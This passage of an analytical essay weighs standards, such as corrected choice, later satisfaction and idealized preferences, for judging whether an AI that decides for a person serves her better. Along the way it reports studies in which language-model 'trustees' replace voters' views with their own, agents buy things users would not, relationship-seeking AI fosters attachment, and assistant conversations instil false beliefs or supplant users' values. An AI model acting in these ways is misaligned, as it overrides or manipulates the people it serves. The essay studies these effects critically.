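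The firm was not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that at roughly half of the firms they studied, the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one across a wide range of medical needs that employees might expect. The expected saving is typically more than $500 a year.

Calling the low-deductible plan a mistake assumes little more than that an employee would rather have more money. But someone without savings might prefer paying an extra $15 a week to facing a sudden $1,000 bill. Bhargava and colleagues ran further experiments with hypothetical choices and concluded that poor understanding of insurance explained the pattern better than an informed wish to avoid high deductibles did. An AI could ask the employee whether a sudden bill is what worries them.

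Few important decisions have this structure. Dana's three options differ in pay, distance from her parents and the kind of work she would do, and none is at least as good as the others in every respect. The health plans show that an AI could choose better than people by their own standards, sometimes saving them hundreds of dollars a year, but they give little evidence of how often it could do so when people have to trade one thing they care about against another.

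### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a looser version of the benchmark to nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people while leaving every option open. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein defends this standard by dividing the cases into three groups.

In the first group, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. In the second group, people know they have trouble controlling themselves. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and finally does after the government puts graphic pictures of lung disease on cigarette packets. Sunstein believes these two groups cover much of ordinary life.

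The third group is harder. Mary would prefer whichever health plan her employer automatically enrolled her in, whether a cheap Bronze plan or an expensive Gold one, and would judge herself better off with it. Sunstein accepts that the standard does not determine which of the two is better for her, though it still rules out any plan she would dislike. He suggests investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. The second suggestion would give an AI some evidence, but the AI would have to assume that Mary is like those people.

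Sunstein was answering Sugden, who sees two ways to interpret the standard. It could refer to people who admit to a problem with self-control, but Sugden doubts that many do. Or it could refer to "latent preferences", which people would act on if they made no errors. In that case Sugden considers the policy "straightforwardly paternalistic". He also argues that people who made no errors would still be influenced by framing. Sunstein illustrates the point with Gretchen, who has no biases and enjoys high-calorie lunches. When her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she starts choosing salad and enjoys it just as much. She makes no error in either case, so we cannot find out which lunch she really prefers by removing errors.

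Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never meant to escape the charge of paternalism. They wanted to limit it to people's means, as a satellite navigation device picks the route but not the destination. To test Sugden's doubt about self-control, he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. This is weaker support than it looks, because the question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue. Someone can also admit to lacking self-control in general without agreeing that eating the dessert in front of her would be an example.

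Sunstein has since extended the idea to AI. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he proposes "choice engines" that would help consumers who lack information or whose biases harm their future selves. Such an engine might show a car buyer what each model will cost in fuel over ten years. Sunstein wants people to remain free to reject its suggestions, because they care about different things. He also warns that companies could build engines that exploit consumers' biases, and that the AI might have biases of its own.

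Advice from such an engine would be enough to correct Dana's misread salary. Cases like Ted's are harder, because the person already has the facts and does something else. Bernheim and Rangel would need evidence of faulty information processing before they discounted such a choice. They believe this evidence exists for drug addiction, where environmental cues cause part of the brain to exaggerate the expected reward. They don't extend that conclusion to everyone who puts off saving or exercise.

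### The rational agent inside the person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue against trying to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned correctly, which they call preference purification. They argue that economists who do this implicitly picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell, made of habits, biases and lapses of attention, keeps it from satisfying them. Psychologists can study the shell, but economists assume that the agent inside it is rational without explaining how its mind would work.

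If no such agent exists, some questions about corrected choice have no answer. One is what Gretchen would pick if the cafeteria's layout had no effect on her, because every cafeteria has some layout. An AI that claimed to know her purified preference between salad and a burger would be making it up. We can still ask what Norma would pick if she remembered what was in the boxes, because she could look inside them.

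One reply is that purification needs no inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, correcting Dana's choice means bringing it into line with her other attitudes, so there is no need to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her who would have chosen differently.

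But there may be more than one way to make a person's attitudes consistent. Hausman (2025), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, mentions the well-known finding that people value a coffee mug about twice as much once someone has given it to them. Suppose a man would pay $4 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than $8. He could become consistent by raising the first figure or lowering the second, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether an AI should buy him a mug at $6.

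Bernheim shares some of the critics' doubts. He thinks people probably don't have a complete set of true preferences in advance, and form an overall judgment only when they need one. His rule doesn't need an inner agent because it compares only choices that people make or would make. As a result, it can't rank the options in cases like the mug, where people choose differently under different framings and nobody can show that either choice rests on a misunderstanding. An AI that always has an answer in such cases must be relying on a further assumption.

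### Inferring what people were thinking

An AI that learns from people's behaviour faces this difficulty in practice. In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that many algorithms predict behaviour when their designers want to know what people want or think. A recommender system predicts clicks, which its designers hope reveal what people want, but people also click mindlessly. An algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses also learns from those they made when tired, although its designers wanted their considered judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms should work backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it, a step they call inversion.

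Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, express the gap as an equation:

error = actual choice − considered choice

The considered choice is what the person would pick after thinking carefully about all the information she could feasibly have had at the time. This standard is much less demanding than the one in full-information theories, which is what she would pick if she knew everything relevant. If Dana turns down a job at a company that unexpectedly triples in value, she has made no error by this standard.

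Leaving people alone makes sense if their errors are close to zero. A nudge makes sense if most people err in the same direction. Recommender systems copy what similar people chose, which works if errors cancel out on average. Suppose two colleagues each save 3% of their pay. On reflection, one would save 6%, and the other, who is about to be evicted, would save nothing. Their errors, measured as actual minus corrected saving, are −3 and +3 percentage points. A nudge towards saving more helps the first and harms the second, and a recommender that copies the average suggests 3%, which is wrong for both.

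An AI cannot tell from a person's choices alone what she would like best, as an example of Bernheim's shows. Suppose that, from all the options that reach a certain level on score u, she picks the one with the highest score s. If u measures how much she would like each option and s measures how eye-catching it is, she settles for the most conspicuous of several acceptable options. If u measures how eye-catching each option is and s measures how much she would like it, she picks her favourite from the options she notices. An AI that should give her what she likes best would maximize u on the first reading and s on the second. Both readings predict the same choices, so no amount of data on her choices could decide between them.

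The AI therefore needs either other evidence, such as what she says she was trying to do, or a model of how people make mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues admit that existing models are too vague for this. For instance, psychologists know that a doctor becomes more likely to call a case negative after a run of positive ones. To correct a particular diagnosis, an algorithm would need the size of this effect after three positive cases, or after ten.

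They suggest a rough test of whether users have reached their considered choices, which is to show a small random sample of them further suggestions and different framings and see whether they change their minds. If Dana still wants to stay after hearing the case for moving put in several ways, her choice probably doesn't depend on how the options were presented. But stubborn people would pass this test even when they were wrong, and someone who had chosen well might fail it because she is suggestible.

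The more modest alternative is to help people find their own errors. In a classic experiment that Ludwig and colleagues describe, students imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect when a rival produced a better and cheaper one. 85% said they would spend the last $1 million. When researchers left out the money already spent, most students said they would not. Ludwig and colleagues put the problem to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which advised ignoring the money already spent. They did not test how many students would have taken that advice.

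Clearer information often corrects only part of the behaviour that looks like error. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, and the rate fell by seven percentage points. Some people had evidently missed court because the form was confusing. Most of those who missed court would apparently have done so even with the clearer form, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they forgot, couldn't get there or decided not to go.

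### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice for elected representatives. A delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what he judges to be in their interests, as Edmund Burke in 1774 told the electors of Bristol he would. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for a set of invented American voters.

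As a delegate, the model read a voter's biography and predicted a yes or no vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well the voter would fare under each vote. In one version it gave each vote a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores with a discount factor, α, between 0 and 1:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee then cast whichever vote had the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the others, while "no" scores 50 throughout. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 300. With α at 0.4, the later periods count for much less and "no" wins by about 83 to 80. So the same estimates can lead to either vote, depending on how much the designer thinks the future should count.

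On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustees that gave weight to the long term generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the invented voters to nearly 100%. On contested subjects, the trustees moved towards the model's own opinion, meaning the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that opinion rose from 63% to 83% with GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% with Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration across the four models tested rose from 59% to 92%.

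Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and biased ones, but their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models replaced voters' opinions with their own. On the subjects where experts agree, every model's own opinion already matched the expert view, so this substitution would have produced much the same improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model acting as a trustee corrects voters' mistakes or ignores their opinions.

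The shift was also much larger for Republican voters. On contested subjects, votes cast for them agreed with the models' own opinions 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. A Republican who opposes more immigration may not have misunderstood anything, and then, by Bernheim's definition, there would be no mistake to correct. The trustees estimated what would be good for each voter, which leaves more room for the models' own values than looking for misunderstandings would.

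GPT-4o mini, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, also changed its trustee votes on tariffs and genetically modified food when the policy was worded differently. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but an AI that is subject to framing effects cannot remove them from someone else's choice.

The voters were invented too, so nobody could ask them whether they accepted the trustee's reasons. To find out whether a trustee corrects mistakes, researchers would have to look for factual errors behind real people's votes, correct only those errors, and see whether the people then voted as the trustee had.

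## Reported satisfaction: how the person rates the result afterwards

The reported-satisfaction benchmark scores each option by the rating the person would give after living with the result. Real people can give such ratings, but Fulay and colleagues' voters were invented, so nobody could ask them what they thought of their trustees. If Dana would rate moving 8 out of 10 and staying 6, an AI that picks the move when she would have stayed has an authority cost of +2. The AI can get that score even if nobody finds a mistake in her reasons for staying.

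The score depends on when someone asks her. Suppose Dana rates her mood on a scale where 0 is neutral. If she moved, she would be lonely for six months, at −2, and then settle at +3. If she stayed, she would be at +2 throughout. The authority cost of staying when the AI would have picked the move is then:

| When Dana gives her rating | If she moves | If she stays | Authority cost |
|---|---|---|---|
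| After three months | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| After five years | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Every month for five years, averaged | +2.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

Her rating also depends on what she is asked to rate. If the question is about her new job, her answer leaves out what the move did to her friendships. If it is about her life as a whole, she may give a high rating because she has fallen in love, which could have happened in either city. She might also like the result but resent the process, for instance if the AI accepted the job without telling her.

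People rate things by comparison, and a rating question may not specify the comparison. Dana could compare her life in the new city with her old life, with what she had hoped for, or with what her friends have. A 6 from someone who expected a 9 may describe a better life than a 7 from someone who expected a 4.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

The case for asking people afterwards rests on a distinction between two meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decision, which economists infer from her choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is when it happens. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which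 toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An AI that learned only from his choices would have no reason to avoid the faulty one.

Experienced utility can itself mean several things. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, and remembered utility is how the person rates the whole episode afterwards. Total utility is what an ideal rating would be if it counted every moment equally:

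total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

u(t) is instant utility at time t, so the formula adds up how she feels over the whole period. Kahneman and colleagues prove that this rule follows from three assumptions: adding a neutral stretch of time makes an episode no better or worse; improving any moment never makes the episode worse; and if two episodes improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same. The last row of Dana's table is this total divided by the number of months.

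People's ratings of an experience afterwards do not follow the total pain they felt. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in for 90 seconds, and during the last 30 the water warmed from 14°C to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one, plus more, yet 69% chose the longer trial when asked which they would rather repeat.

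According to Kahneman and colleagues, people's memory of an episode roughly follows the average of its most intense moment and its end, while its length hardly counts. Most participants, 21 people, felt clearly less pain as the cold water warmed in the longer of two trials. On a scale from 0 to 14, their pain averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds, when the short trial ended, and 4.4 at 90 seconds, when the long one ended. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the average of the worst moment and the end is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of these 21 people, 17 preferred to repeat the longer trial.

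In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. Patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure as less bad. An AI that aimed only for good ratings afterwards would therefore have a reason to add discomfort that a patient would refuse at the time.

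These episodes were short and people could only endure them, so the pattern may not hold for five years in a new city. Kahneman and colleagues also say that experienced utility is the right standard only where someone has already judged that experience is what matters. If Dana stays to care for her father, she may accept being less happy and still think she chose well.

### Mispredicted feelings

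People often misjudge how an option will make them feel, so an AI that predicts this better could pick one they would later rate higher. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe an "impact bias", a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect our feelings. One cause is that people focus on the event and forget everything else that will occupy them. Dana may picture evenings without her parents but not the colleagues, errands and television that would fill most of them.

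Another cause is that people don't expect to recover as quickly as they do. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) argues that people are mostly unaware of their "psychological immune system", the mental processes that soften bad experiences. Participants in its six studies overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, an election defeat or a rejection by an employer.

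Exaggerating predicted feelings leads to a worse choice only when it changes how the options rank. If Dana doubled every feeling she predicted, she would still rank her options correctly, but she can rank them wrongly if she exaggerates one side more than the other. Suppose that after moving, missing her family would lower her happiness by 1 point and more interesting work would raise it by 2. If she triples the loss and predicts the gain correctly, she expects moving to leave her 1 point worse off, so she stays, when moving would have left her 1 point better off. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) discusses this kind of error as a reason for governments to judge policies by people's experience rather than their choices.

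Later research suggests that the bias is smaller than it first seemed. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people can usually tell whether an experience will be good or bad, and their errors are about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people predict their feelings about an event more accurately than how they will feel "in general" after it. Dana might know quite well how she will feel about living far from her parents, but still overestimate how much it will affect her mood on an ordinary day.

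A speed-dating experiment suggests how an AI could do better. Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. As Time describes it, some saw his photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how highly another woman had rated her own date with him. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports that the second group predicted their enjoyment more accurately, although participants believed the profile would be more useful. An AI with ratings from thousands of people who had moved away from their families might likewise predict Dana's satisfaction better than she could. But those people's lives after moving would vary more than five-minute dates with the same man, so their ratings may be a less reliable guide.

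### The option she never lives through

Suppose the AI accepts the job for Dana, and two years later she rates her new life 8 out of 10. To score the AI's choice, we also need the rating she would have given if she had stayed, which might have been 5 or 9. She can guess by imagining two years that never happened, but people are bad at imagining even their own futures.

A company doesn't show that its agent chooses well by reporting that 90% of users are happy with the agent's choices. If 95% would have been happy with their own choices, the agent made things worse. Comparing these users with people who decided for themselves doesn't solve the problem, because people who hand over their decisions may differ in other ways, such as being richer or more easily pleased.

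Adaptation makes differences between options harder to detect. Dana might rate her life 7 after two years in either place because she has got used to it. If she would feel equally good in both, the authority cost at that point is zero, and by this benchmark it no longer matters who decided. But she may rate a lonelier life 7 because she has forgotten what it was like to have her family nearby, and we couldn't tell from her rating which had happened. This is a version of the worry Gabriel takes from Sen, that people in poor circumstances learn to want less.

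People also tend to find reasons to like what they have. The psychological immune system that would help Dana recover from a bad move could also lead her to believe it had been a good one. Her rating may also depend partly on who made the choice. She may defend a choice more strongly if she made it herself, in which case people would get higher ratings than AI systems even when both chose equally well. Or she may rate a bad result less harshly if she can blame the AI for it.

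### Levitt's coin tosses

Random assignment can supply the missing comparison for a group of people, but never for one person. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) recruited people who were struggling with a decision and had them toss a virtual coin on a website. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant leaving things as they were. He surveyed them two and six months later. Because chance determined who got heads, the two groups should have been alike beforehand in traits such as income and temperament.

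Surprisingly many people did what the coin told them. The website recorded 22,511 usable tosses. In the 10,094 responses that Levitt analysed from the two-month survey, those who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to report a change. For decisions that independent raters considered important, the difference was 11.1 points. Levitt used this difference to estimate what the change itself did to people's happiness:

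effect of a change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, the estimated effect at six months was 2.15 points on a scale that ran from 1 to 10, according to an earlier version of Levitt's paper. The heads group was 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made a change by then, so it must have been only about 0.24 points happier on average (0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15). The estimate comes from attributing this whole difference to the roughly one person in nine whose action depended on the coin, which makes it imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.9 to 3.4 points.

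The results for single decisions are much less reliable. For people wondering whether to move, as Dana is, the coin made almost no difference to whether they moved in the first two months. Dividing by that near-zero difference gave an estimated effect of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error many times larger. At six months the estimate was 3.2 points, which could still easily be due to chance.

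The estimated effect of an important change on happiness depended on when people were surveyed. Two months after the toss, it was only 0.55 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The wording of the question also mattered. At two months, Levitt asked people whether they had made the correct decision, and scored their answers 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for anything else. An important change raised this score by 0.46, a large and statistically clear effect, though it had not yet measurably raised happiness. The correlation between people's answers about happiness and about the correctness of their decision was only 0.18. Across all the decisions, the average score was 0.59 for having decided correctly, but 0.85 when Levitt asked whether people would do the same again with perfect foresight. An AI company could make its agent look much better by choosing the question about foresight.

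Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His evidence applies to people who were so torn that a coin could sway them, and most of them were young, male, well educated and fans of his work. If Dana is quite sure she wants to stay, we can infer little about her from the result. Many people also didn't answer the later surveys. Among people whose friends reported what they had done, 86% of those who had obeyed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who had not. Levitt thought such biases were more likely to exaggerate the coin's influence on people's actions than to distort the estimated effect on happiness.

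Everyone in the experiment flipped a coin, so it compares changing with not changing, but doesn't compare the coin's picks with people's own. To measure how having an AI decide affects satisfaction, researchers could find decisions where the AI and the person disagree, choose at random whose pick takes effect, and later ask everyone the same question. People would have to agree to accept the AI's pick even if they didn't want it, and they would agree more readily when choosing a restaurant than when deciding about marriage.

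### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to this design. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy, and received $100 each to spend. AI agents then posted the items, haggled and closed deals for the employees without checking back with them. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

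Anthropic ran that market alongside three others with the same people and goods. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. With Opus, sellers earned $2.68 more for the same item and buyers paid $2.45 less, which is substantial given that the median item cost $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

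Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them by 0.22 points out of 7, but this difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

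Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets. The ratings may well have missed the loss. With around three sales and three purchases each, people gained only about $14 from having the stronger agent, and someone who sees a bike sell for $38 has little reason to think it could have sold for $65. The fairness question was also a poor way to detect the loss, because a buyer and a seller can both consider either $12 or $15 a fair price for the same lamp, and an average rating near 4 could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

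However, the rankings are weaker evidence that people didn't notice. Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they could compare what they got with what they might have got. More of them preferred the stronger agent's results. With 28 people, the figures are consistent with anywhere from about 40% to almost 80% of such users preferring those results, so a larger experiment might have found a clear preference.

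The prices also didn't reflect everything people cared about. One participant asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because the buyers and sellers were his colleagues. He might prefer a friendly sale at $12 to one at $15 that took haggling. Another had his agent talk like an unlucky cowboy, probably for fun. The deals also differed between markets, so a person could reasonably prefer the market where she paid a little more but got the bike she wanted.

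One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste perfectly, but Anthropic notes that he probably wouldn't have made the purchase himself, so it probably fails as a prediction of his choice. Measured in money, it would look like a good deal if the price was low. He might give a high rating if asked how much he liked the snowboard and a low one if asked whether he was glad to have bought it.

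Project Deal compares two AI agents, and none of its markets had people trading for themselves, so it cannot be used to measure an authority cost. Participants also gave their ratings before exchanging any goods, so the ratings do not reflect any experience of using them. Still, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that many were happy to avoid haggling.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

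Repeated ratings over a month can differ considerably from a single rating. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 3,534 British adults, 2,028 of whom talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The rest talked to it once. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", and randomly assigned people to the different versions. At one extreme the model joked, professed feelings and showed interest in a friendship, and at the other it was cold and formal.

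In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose at about the same rate. If that had continued, the gap would have closed in just over two more weeks, but the study ended there. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

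Meanwhile, the participants grew more attached to the AI. Each week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and the average rose for every version, somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Psychologists distinguish "liking" something, which means enjoying it, from "wanting" it, which means being driven to seek it out. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of the participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. They would expect one more person to follow this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

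A month of friendlier conversation did not improve psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection. The difference in emotional health between people who used relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI was zero to two decimal places, and the data rule out all but a very small effect. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking AI, but this benefit also faded over the month.

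A company that asked its users to choose a version after one conversation would have greatly overestimated how much more they would enjoy the friendlier one a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on this kind of early rating. The final ratings still favoured the friendlier versions, by a smaller margin, so they remained the better choice by this benchmark. Anyone who thinks they were not better must rely on the health questionnaires or object to the attachment itself. A further difficulty is that people who had used a relationship-seeking AI became more interested in future AI companionship, so the AI was changing the wants by which they would later judge it.

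### Ratings before and after acting on advice

People may also change their minds about an AI's help once they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgments with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. One example is a user who asks whether her partner is manipulative, gets a confident yes and sends a break-up message the AI wrote. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but milder ones were much more common, especially in conversations about relationships.

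Sharma and colleagues also studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted the AI's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that the AI drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

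Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so their results don't show that people liked the advice at first and regretted it once they had followed it. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret. People who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up, so the method itself partly explains the lower ratings. Many users who acted on the advice may never have returned to the conversation, whether they were happy with the result or not. Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people tend to rate conversations that were especially good or bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both.

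These ratings matter beyond the study because companies use such ratings to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that learns from human judgments to score an AI's answers, on 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from an AI. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common. Training on ratings may therefore be less harmful than the thumbs-up figures suggest, though using this model did not much reduce the behaviour either.

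Users who came to believe something false were an exception to the pattern of regret. They gave more thumbs up than average even when they appeared to have acted on the belief, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of them still believed it. Asking for ratings later would not correct the ratings of users who never discover the error. Assigning people at random would not correct them either, because those the AI misled might still give higher ratings than those it did not. The misled users' satisfaction depends on a belief they would reject if they knew the facts, so we can count it against the AI only by asking what they would want if they knew them.

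## Idealized preferences: what the person would want after full reflection

The idealized-preference benchmark scores options by what the person would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. An AI that misleads her can therefore score badly even if she stays satisfied and never discovers the error.

Corrected choice keeps a person's priorities fixed, but full reflection can also change them. An idealized Dana might have reconsidered how much her parents, her pay and her fear of change should count.

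### The informed self and the actual one

In one version of the idea, from 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. Nobody may praise, shame or reward her during the process, so only the information can change what she wants. Suppose Dana dreads unfamiliar cities because she once spent a miserable year at a boarding school. Her dread is irrational in Brandt's sense if it fades when she keeps reminding herself how little those cities resemble the school, and rational if it persists, even if her friends find it odd.

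Peter Railton added a step in 1986. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition, which begins with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with full knowledge of himself and his environment and no faults in how he chooses means to his ends. We then ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's condition and circumstances. In short:

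X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's place

The extra step matters because the two selves need different things. Dana has never seen the distant city and might learn a lot from a weekend there, while Dana+, her informed self, knows it perfectly and would gain nothing. If the benchmark used what Dana+ wants for herself, it would give the weekend a score of zero. Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy. Railton avoids it here because Dana+ would want Dana to make the trip.

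Railton's account also allows Dana to be wrong about her own good. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton holds that something is good for a person because of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Dana's AI can therefore also be wrong about what is good for her.

### Why it can count as her own standard

Dana+ starts with Dana's desires and temperament and adds only facts and clearer thinking. If her brother went through the same process, he might end up preferring the city. Moving would then be better for him, while staying would be better for her.

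Railton also held that something can be good for a person only if she could find it attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware of it. A view without this condition would be, in his words, "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her own.

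Sarch (2010) rejects the condition and argues that none of the philosopher Connie Rosati's five arguments for a version of it succeeds. If he is right, something could be good for Dana even if she could never care about it. But it would be strange to call that thing better by her own lights, so anyone who claims that an AI chooses better in that sense still needs the condition.

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Does Dana+ favour moving because it is best for Dana, or is it best for Dana because Dana+ favours it? If it is best for some other reason, Dana+ is only a good detector of that reason, and we could replace her with a better one. The benchmark assumes instead that her preference makes the option better. For this to work, Dana+ has to be able to compare Dana's possible lives, her wishes have to carry authority over Dana, and careful reflection has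 to produce one Dana+ rather than several who disagree. Philosophers have challenged all of these assumptions.

### Can one mind compare every life?

To compare Dana's options properly, Dana+ needs to know what each life would be like from the inside. She would have to experience the lives, because someone who has never felt anything like an experience cannot tell from a written description how much it would matter to her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable", in large part because he doubts that one mind could have all this knowledge at once.

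Some lives, however, depend on not having experienced the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what the wider society offers. Someone who had already lived in that society could join an Amish community, but her memories would keep her from learning what that person's life is like.

Perhaps Dana+ could forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end. She might then remember loving the quiet in one life and finding the same quiet unbearable in another. She could have both memories and still not know which reaction to trust. She would also have far more than three lives to remember, because the same move could lead to Dana falling in love or losing the job within a month.

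The best reply is that useful comparisons don't require complete knowledge. Someone who has spent ten years in a village and ten in a city can give good advice about choosing between them, even though each experience has affected how they see the other. Dana+ may only need to know much more than Dana does about the main differences between Dana's options.

This makes the benchmark usable for many practical decisions, but the standard is no longer fixed, because "fully informed" describes one state, while people can be better informed to any degree. Dana might want to go after talking to three people who had moved, and want to stay after talking to thirty. Somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and that decision can change which option she would prefer.

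### Would the adviser be a stranger?

Rosati calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that we should listen to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Railton sets a similar condition, and Rosati uses it against accounts like his. Anyone who had experienced hundreds of lives would probably end up with a different personality. Dana+ might see Sunday lunch with Dana's parents as sweet but trivial. If Dana+ recommends moving, Dana can fairly answer that the advice reflects someone else's priorities.

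Sobel imagines a worse case in which Dana+ sees Dana's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and concludes that Dana would be better off dead.

Railton's definition provides part of a reply, because Dana+ has to consider what she would want in Dana's place, with Dana's tastes and limits. If Dana enjoys the lunches, Dana+ cannot dismiss them on the grounds that they would bore her. But the definition only settles what she must take into account. How much weight she gives to Dana's enjoyment still depends on her own character, which the other lives have changed.

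Rosati also argues that these accounts identify a person with the motives she has now, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replies that her ideals can count among her motives. If Dana is cautious but wishes she were braver, Dana+ is built from both the caution and the wish.

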